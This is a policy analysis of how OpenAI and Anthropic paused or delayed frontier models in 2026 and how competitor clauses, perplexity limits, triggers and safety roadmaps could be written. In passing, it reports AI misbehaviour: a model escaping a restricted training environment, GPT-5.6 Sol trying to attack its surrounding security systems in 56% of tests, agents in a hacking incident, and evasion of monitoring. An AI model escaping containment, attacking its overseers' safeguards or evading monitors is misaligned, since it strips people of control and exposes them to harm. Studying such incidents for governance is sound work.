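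No threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework prompted that pause. The framework became relevant on the night of 6 August, when tests of an upcoming model, Astra, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so OpenAI said it would slow its work on Astra until they were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, protected its weights more strongly, and monitored all its work as an agent. It also paused internal projects using Astra that did not meet the new security standard. On 18 August, a significant number of these projects were still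 paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

OpenAI sensibly strengthened security when it only suspected that Astra met the threshold. Confirming this took until 1 September, so a rule that required proof would have left the model under weaker security for another 25 days. Acting on suspicion is one way to handle the inconclusive tests that Anthropic had cited when it rewrote its policy.

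The rule still took effect late, because OpenAI had to train Astra before it could find out what Astra could do. It then had to build much of the required isolation while its researchers waited, the same time-to-build problem that Alder faced with its filter. If OpenAI had prepared the secure systems earlier, it would have had to stop less work.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

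### What the August pause cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how much money it had cost. Its automated detectors check a model's internal activity with every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the work.

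This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model runs it covers. With a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI could therefore do about 83% (100/120) as much of the covered work as it could without monitoring. The loss across the whole company is smaller because the requirement doesn't cover everything OpenAI runs.

It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up by delaying. Altman said that the next model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also reports that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had grown to $6.7 billion while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. So OpenAI slowed down while it was behind on sales, whereas the players in the AI race experiment tended to take more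 risks when they fell behind. But OpenAI had also just suffered a very public security failure, which gave it commercial reasons to look careful.

Outsiders had little way to check OpenAI's account. 刘 reports that online commenters asked what evidence outsiders could see that the company had met its new standard. Some suspected a marketing exercise, or wondered whether AI developers would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Nothing in the article supports either suspicion in this case, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or because its model is disappointing.

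### A release, then another halt

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. In one evaluation, the model found two previously unknown software flaws and combined them in an attack. In another, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, and began offering it to the public within days.

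OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It accepted that this would also hold back some businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems, Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

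The evidence that Astra would behave was encouraging, but most of it came from OpenAI. The company designed and marked tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, a test based on a known incident can't show how a model would behave in a new kind of situation.

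OpenAI seems to have done what its framework required. It tightened security during development, published its finding, and released the model only after deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" and leaves the decision to the company's leadership. Outside testers have since confirmed how well Astra can attack computer systems, but they have published much less about how well its safeguards hold up.

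On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which it had held back until new safety and security requirements were in place. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The escape suggests that OpenAI had been too confident about the security of its training environments, though it doesn't show that the safeguards on the public version of Astra had failed.

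GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, just over two months after GPT-6 Astra. The two halts may have slowed research, but they did not lead to a long gap between OpenAI's releases.

### Anthropic's unannounced pause

In August, Anthropic appeared to be the developer that hadn't slowed down. Its latest risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to sell Model 2, but staff were using it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and data production, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). One critic told Axios that if Anthropic alone made no commitment to pause internally, it would probably reach AGI first.

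A restricted release keeps a model off the market, which protects the public from people who might misuse it. But as the critic pointed out, the developer can still use the model to build the next one sooner.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. This made it the second leading developer to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was already under way when critics complained that Anthropic hadn't paused. A secret pause may make a company's own models safer, but it can't reassure a rival or encourage it to slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company must be able to see that the other has stopped.

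### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was a fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

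Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to improve alignment. He had considered a pause pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these risks.

His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one of them without waiting for others. It promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments worldwide.

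Anthropic acted on this promise within eleven weeks. By 30 November, the evaluators working inside the company included METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). They address a problem that Amodei had admitted in September. Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, he said, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

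OpenAI's leaders were already saying similar things. In August, Altman had written that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported. By early December, Mowshowitz had titled part of his review of Amodei's next essay "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". This public support required little of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, because neither company had yet agreed to a schedule that the other could check.

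### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei announced further steps on 30 November, but news outlets disagreed about the main one. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks. Lotz reported a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

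Lotz was right. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. The confusion probably arose because Anthropic had separately paused some releases until its filters against misuse improved. It had also limited its staff's use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring.

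Customers notice a paused release at once. But a delay to pretraining affects products that might not appear for months, so the public would struggle to detect it, or to notice if Anthropic quietly ended it early. The evaluators inside the company could presumably tell.

Amodei said Anthropic chose to delay pretraining to meet a higher standard, and not because of an incident or a credible suspicion of one. The company was under new commercial pressure. It went public on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and in mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched its newest model. Anthropic kept the delay anyway, and Amodei said it might become longer.

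Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. It is long enough to lose first place on Epoch's index, where Google DeepMind twice held the lead for less than a month. But it is shorter than the average gap between new records, so it would be unlikely to remove Anthropic from the leading group. Amodei also puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is in that range, six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of it.

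The other new step is that, for the first 14 days after training any future model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei called it an experiment and a "first small step".

The 14-day wait would probably slow progress only slightly. If a company replaces its best internal model every 100 days, its researchers would be without the newest model 14% of the time, and they could still use the previous one. The loss would be especially small when the new model is only modestly better. Anthropic also decides when training has ended and whether a model advances the frontier, so it has some control over when the wait begins and whether it applies. Evaluators could check both decisions if they can see training records and internal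 use.

### Has any company used its competitor clause?

| Episode | What prompted it | Known cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April to June | The model's hacking ability | About two months of general sales | Its absence from general sale, and its abilities through AISI |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer | An incident | Two weeks, with a longer hold on the largest run | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
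| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August | The Critical threshold | Paused research and extra monitoring | Astra's abilities, more than its safeguards |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | Incidents | Several weeks of training | Nothing until Anthropic disclosed it |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | An incident | Another interruption to training | OpenAI's incident report |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Its own decision | At least six weeks | The delay, through evaluators inside the company |
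| Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait, November | Its own decision | Two weeks' use of each new model in some research | Compliance, through the same evaluators |

A rival's model prompted none of these steps, and no company appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause by early December 2026. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI, because its clause requires a public acknowledgement before it relaxes its safeguards. In its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI cites its own tests, the Hugging Face incident and rapid internal progress, and names no competitor. It also announces stricter requirements, whereas the clause allows it to loosen them.

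Anthropic's position is less clear. It delayed its next model in the same month it told investors that it had met the capability threshold in its competitor clauses. It looks like Anthropic was following the "in the lead" clause, but Amodei describes the delay as voluntary and doesn't claim the clear lead that the clause requires.

In June, Anthropic objected to the government's restrictions by pointing to rival systems, which is the reasoning behind a competitor clause, but it was disputing an order rather than changing its own policy. Anthropic could also rely on marginal risk in an internal decision without outsiders learning of it until the next risk report.

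The clauses may have gone unused because the situations they describe, such as a rival releasing a dangerous model with much weaker safeguards, never clearly arose. GPT-5.5 put pressure on Anthropic in April by matching its model's hacking ability, but that alone doesn't trigger the clauses. OpenAI also had little need to relax its rules, because it could follow them as it interpreted them and still release Astra in early September. Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would be as patient if the safeguards took six months and a rival were already selling an equally capable model.

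### Were the delays long enough?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait in each generation of Claude almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations would pass between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. The waits would then gain 84 days in total, and even that assumes no other progress during them.

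He admits that his guess of six generations has little support. But the resulting 84 days also looks poor by Amodei's own standard, since in September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legally required waits of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, those would gain 360 to 540 days, roughly what he had hoped for. The wait Anthropic has adopted is less than a quarter of even the shorter one he proposed.

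Häggström considers this difference the central failing. He thinks a company that is on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Anthropic complains that a company that pauses alone only hands the lead to others. SURA's supporters reply that a leading company that stopped could also alarm governments and the public into acting.

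Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a remarkable promise, but it depends on the company's own beliefs, which outsiders can't observe. The company would also have a lot of money at stake when judging whether its beliefs had changed.

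Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts, but does not argue, that careful work can make the risk acceptable. He agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But he is much less confident that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence, and he points out that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if it is. He finds that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are hard to see. The November pause in releases may have been partly forced, since the government had already restricted Anthropic's models once that year.

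The delays required real sacrifices, and Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, as Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. A company that only wanted good publicity could have given up less. Still, the critics are right that these steps fall well short of what Amodei says is needed, and he agrees that they are only a beginning.

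Anthropic's next decision, due in January, is whether to start training or extend its delay. Amodei has said the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". If Anthropic starts training then, its evaluators may be able to say how much its security and alignment have improved. But they couldn't show that it had started too soon, because only Anthropic can judge whether it is satisfied.

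## How should the conditions for changing a commitment be written?

A well-written condition for changing a commitment would let two outsiders with the same evidence agree on whether the company had met it. If the condition depends on the company's own satisfaction, outsiders have nothing to check.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it measures | How a company can game it | What a rival's jump does |
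|---|---|---|---|
| Its own model's capability | Whether the model can do something dangerous | Test half-heartedly, or treat a mixed result as a pass | Nothing directly, though the safeguard may now do less good |
| A rival's capability | What a competitor's model can do | Treat a rumour or a benchmark score as proof | Activates the trigger when outsiders know least |
| The size of the lead | How long a rival would need to catch up | Report a shorter lead than it believes it has | Can end the duty overnight |
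| A date | Time | Deliver something unfinished, or move the date | Nothing, so a safeguard can be on schedule and still too late |
| An incident | Harm or a near miss | Define incidents narrowly, or avoid looking for them | Nothing until something goes wrong |

A company's own capability is the steadiest of these triggers, because a competitor's release doesn't change what the company's own model can do. OpenAI could act on its "Critical" threshold in August without learning anything about its competitors. But the company running the test also has the most to lose from a positive result. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

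The American lead over China is much harder to measure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and seek an international deal. If China kept racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months. If the United States wanted to keep three months in reserve, it could give up three to nine months, and a sudden Chinese advance could reduce that to nothing.

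Dates and incidents are easier to verify but don't reflect how fast the danger is growing. A date works well as a default, as it did for the gun limit in the 1936 naval treaty. Incidents prompted several of the pauses in 2026, but those pauses came after something had already gone wrong.

A commitment can combine these triggers. An advance in the company's own capability, or an incident, should be enough to require tighter safeguards. Only a rival's public release should allow the company to loosen them, and that permission should expire on a set date. Of these triggers, the company's lead over its rivals is the weakest basis for a binding duty.

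### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a single number for comparing developers. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure, perplexity, describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

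loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better for both measures.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began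 solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026).

OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

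Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. His main objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own capability index:

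| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same problem on a smaller scale. They had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

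Kaplan also argues that a company could worsen its loss without weakening its model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

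Comparing companies is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models both give the correct next word a probability of 1/4. Birch's model treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 4. Alder's splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 each, so its perplexity is 2, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, and that the proposal's defenders replied that adjusting for this would be easy. It probably would be, if an independent body scored every model on the same secret text and calculated perplexity per character instead of per token.

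Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler versions could be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

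Two pieces of evidence suggest how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly since. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models of equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

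The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues report that he had already named progress outside pretraining as a weakness. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on perplexity, because even a limit with gaps slows progress somewhat and developers could improve it. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. A company that then left the agreement could use all of those methods at once, causing the kind of capability jump that the other developers' commitments would have to survive.

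Perplexity is most useful as an early warning. A new low should require a company to run more tests, but a high score shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe. Perplexity is also of little use for judging a rival that doesn't publish it. Training computation is no better as a single measure. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

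### Rewriting the threshold for automated research

Even a company that sets its own measure can struggle to define it. Anthropic's competitor clauses depend on its threshold for automating AI research, and the company has changed the wording of that threshold twice since February 2026.

The test in Version 3.0 was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These are very different, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double progress if they are short of computing power.

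In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning. It compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It also required automation to be a plausible cause and the trend to be one that could lead to further acceleration. The causal condition matters because progress can speed up for other reasons. On Epoch's index, for example, it sped up sharply in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived.

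In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as the best pace Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Further acceleration must now seem "likely", not just possible as before.

The choice of wording can decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Suppose progress would be 10 points a year without AI's help, its best sustained pace before AI contributed was 14, and it is now 22. Anthropic would have crossed the threshold under the April wording, which sets it at 20, but not under the July wording, which also requires the pace to reach 28.

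Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change, since the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement rather than steady progress. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the revision made the threshold harder to cross when METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed it. Whatever the motive, a company that edits a test while close to failing it will struggle to persuade anyone that the edit was neutral. It could reduce suspicion by publishing its results under both the old and the new wording for a year.

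Giving outsiders better access helps only up to a point. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined private evidence and could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. A large part of the difficulty is that nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic's policy suggests a partial remedy, which is to add earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

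### How often would an alarm be right?

Dangerous surprises are rare compared with ordinary releases, so even a good test gives many false alarms. In a hypothetical example, rivals release 20 models a year and one of them changes the risk. A test detects 90% of such changes and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless releases. In an average year it gives 0.9 correct alarms and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false ones, so about 32% of its alarms (0.9/2.8) are correct.

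A second, independent test can be used in two ways:

| Rule | Real changes caught | False alarms a year | Alarms that are right | Chance of a false alarm within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 1.9 | 32% | 86% |
| Both tests must agree | 81% | 0.19 | 81% | 17% |
| Either test is enough | 99% | 3.6 | 22% | 98% |

The last column matters most for a company looking for an excuse to loosen its safeguards. With one test, it would find a false reason to do so in 86 years out of 100. Requiring two tests cuts that to 17 years, but the company then misses almost a fifth of real changes instead of a tenth.

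The right rule depends on which mistake does more harm. A company should loosen safeguards only when both tests are met, since missing a real change only keeps it under its ordinary rules for longer. Meeting either test should be enough to tighten safeguards, at least for minor precautions such as restricting access while staff investigate.

These figures assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both rely on the same leaked benchmark, only 46% of the alarms they both raise are correct. Two teams with different methods therefore provide much better confirmation than one team that runs its test twice. The missile gap shows that a false alarm can also outlast the evidence for it unless someone has a duty to reverse the response.

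### A redrafted competitor clause

OpenAI announced its competitor clause in two sentences. A fuller version might contain these terms, with invented numbers:

1. OpenAI may use this clause only after another developer has released a model that reaches OpenAI's "High" level of capability and whose safeguards fail the tests OpenAI sets for its own.
2. Two testing teams that share no staff, funding or test material must each confirm both facts.
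3. The Safety Advisory Group must recommend the change, and a committee of directors with no management role must approve it. OpenAI names the directors who voted for it.
4. An outside evaluator reads all the evidence and publishes an opinion within 14 days. The change can't take effect if the evaluator finds that the evidence doesn't satisfy term 2.
5. OpenAI may relax only safeguards against harms that the rival's model already makes possible, and they must stay stronger than the rival's. One change may raise the rate at which testers defeat a safeguard by at most half, and all changes together may at most double it.
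6. OpenAI may never use this clause to weaken the security of its models' weights, the monitoring of its own agents, its reporting of incidents, or the safeguards it requires during development.
7. Each change ends after 60 days unless OpenAI goes through terms 2 to 4 again.
8. OpenAI restores the stricter safeguard within seven days if the rival repairs or withdraws its model, if either testing team retracts its finding, or if someone uses the weakness to cause serious harm. Until then, it keeps the stricter safeguard in working order.
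9. An amendment that loosens this clause takes effect 90 days after OpenAI publishes it.

The first two terms replace OpenAI's promise to "rigorously confirm" that the risk has changed with a standard of evidence that others can apply. They exclude rumours and models that a rival uses only internally. If Anthropic had an equivalent clause, OpenAI's April release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview at hacking, would have met the first term only if the model's safeguards had also failed Anthropic's tests.

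Term 3 lets the Safety Advisory Group block a loosening of the commitment instead of only advising on it, and takes the final decision away from the people who run the product schedule. Naming the directors makes them answerable, but they still care about sales, so term 4 adds an evaluator with no stake in them. Anthropic's policy has useful rules for choosing an evaluator, which forbid the evaluator from having a financial interest in the company and require its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the choice. The policy gives reviewers 30 days, more than half the average time between new capability records, so the redraft gives them 14.

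OpenAI's existing rule requires its safeguards to remain better than the rival's, but still lets it weaken them a great deal. Suppose testers defeat OpenAI's filter in 4% of attempts and the rival's in 60%. OpenAI could let its own rate rise to 59% and still be more protective than the rival, provided it judged that this didn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. Under term 5, the rate could rise to 6% after one change and could never exceed 8%. Alder couldn't use such a clause to release its model with no filter, but it might be able to release an early version that let slightly more through.

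The floor in term 6 covers dangers from OpenAI's own models, which a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce. Terms 7 and 8 make the stricter level the default again. Expiry is especially important if the rival's model is open-weight, because its developer can't recall it and the return rule might otherwise never apply. Keeping the old safeguard ready costs money, but without it OpenAI could need months to return to the stricter level.

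Term 9 addresses the way Anthropic got out of its commitment in February, by amending the policy itself. OpenAI could still change its mind, but staff, customers and governments would have three months to object, and amending the clause would take longer than using it.

### Loopholes and hidden safeguards

One objection to detailed conditions is that a company can follow them to the letter and still defeat their purpose. Exact rules also produce pointless violations. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, partly because its staff were improving the tests. It has since moved from fixed lists of tests and controls, which it found too rigid, towards asking for a convincing overall argument.

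Models may beat a particular benchmark within a year, which is a good reason not to name one in a clause. It is a much weaker reason to leave out who decides on a change, how far one change may go and when it ends, because a capability jump doesn't make those terms obsolete. Vague wording also leaves a loophole, because the company under pressure gets to interpret it. Larsen and colleagues make a similar point about perplexity, which they consider easier to game than it looks but harder to game than a promise to write a good safety argument. A clause can also state its purpose in one sentence and let the outside evaluator reject a change that follows the terms but defeats that purpose.

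The other objection, that a company can't observe its rivals' safeguards, is only partly true. Anyone with access to a public model can try to get past its filters, but security against theft and the monitoring of internal agents are much harder to judge from outside. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well a company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power, with evaluators inside the company to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strong auditing could keep errors in the reported division of computing power to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. But knowing how a rival divides its computing power would show how hard it is working to advance its AI, not how well it protects its models.

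If a company can't find out whether a rival's safeguards are weak, the redraft keeps the strict rule in force. The rival's secrecy never counts as evidence of weak safeguards, so the company can't use it as an excuse. Supporters of conditional promises can fairly object that this lets the most secretive developer hold its competitors to a standard it ignores. The redraft is easiest to defend when the strict rule costs a company a few weeks of sales. If following the rule would mean losing its place among the leading developers, the company will probably amend the clause and wait out the 90 days.

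## How should a safety roadmap be staged?

A safety roadmap should start work early on safeguards that take a long time to develop, so that they are ready if a rival's release makes the danger arrive sooner. Strict rules about loosening existing safeguards don't help a company that has no stronger ones to deploy at that point. The most detailed public example of a roadmap is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company has updated repeatedly since February 2026.

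### Anthropic's goals and their results

Anthropic (2026) hopes its roadmap will be a "forcing function", a public deadline that gets departments with other priorities to work together. It also intends to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026), keeps the original wording of goals the company has met, changed or dropped.

| Goal | Set in 2026 | Due | State in late November 2026 |
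|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | February | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | February | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no successor |
| Proposals for policymakers | February | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Plan and simulate a highly secure research environment | April | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", but without the physical security |
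| Prototype a check that outputs come from the right model | April | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Keep Claude in line with its constitution | February | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Proposal on independent evaluators inside AI companies | October | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Outdo outsiders at breaking its own filters | February | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | February | 1 January 2027 | Open |
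| Record and analyse all critical AI development | February | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Framework on the pace of AI development | October | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security "across the board" | February | 1 July 2027 | Open, and extended in October |

The clearest success was in red-teaming, or attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic compared an automated system with the outsiders it rewards for getting past its biological-weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. The system took a day or two, while the humans took weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had announced in February what it would compare, so it couldn't easily switch to an easier test afterwards.

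Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting that goal. It was highly confident about the two goals due in April, which were small first steps. A larger goal concerned the constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. For this goal, Anthropic had high confidence in the ordinary alignment tests and moderate confidence in those that examine a model's inner workings. It now reports the second kind of test for every new model, but it did less red-teaming of its own alignment arguments than it had intended, so it seems to have fallen short on work it knew how to do.

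### New information or slippage?

Some of the revisions clearly followed from what Anthropic had learned. It stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres as it began building more of its own.

The delay to the secure research environment is harder to classify. On 2 April, Anthropic promised an inventory of the necessary components and a first estimate of costs and timing by 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could speed up the broader security programme. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Both reasons are reasonable, but outsiders can't judge whether the delay was worthwhile until July 2027, when the broader programme is due.

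Anthropic still finished the study. By October, it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which is less ambitious than isolating all of its research. But if it had dropped the project in May because of its doubts, it would have learned much less about what was possible.

The missing physical security looks more like slippage. The original plan included it, but Anthropic left it out "in favor of other work" and recorded the goal as completed anyway. The constitution goal also ended without a replacement, so the roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic decided that data retention didn't need a public date because its internal processes put enough pressure on staff. The work may well continue, but outsiders have no deadline to check it against.

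None of the twelve updates up to October mentions a competitor. A greater problem is that the dates of the large goals stayed the same while AI progress sped up. A company can meet every date on such a roadmap and still finish too late. Anthropic had thought AI might automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November 2026 it told investors that it had already reached its threshold for automated research, but its full monitoring of AI development was not due for almost two months, and its broader security programme was not due for almost eight.

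No other leading developer appears to have published a comparable list of dated safety goals, although Williams and Freund hoped others would follow Anthropic. The nearest equivalent comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from several AI companies. It plans for the strongest of RAND's five security levels.

### Security against state hackers

RAND (2024) ranks the protection of a model's weights by the attackers it could stop. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers. Such an operation may involve about 100 people, a year of work and up to $10 million, according to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*. SL5 is for protection against a state's top-priority operations, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

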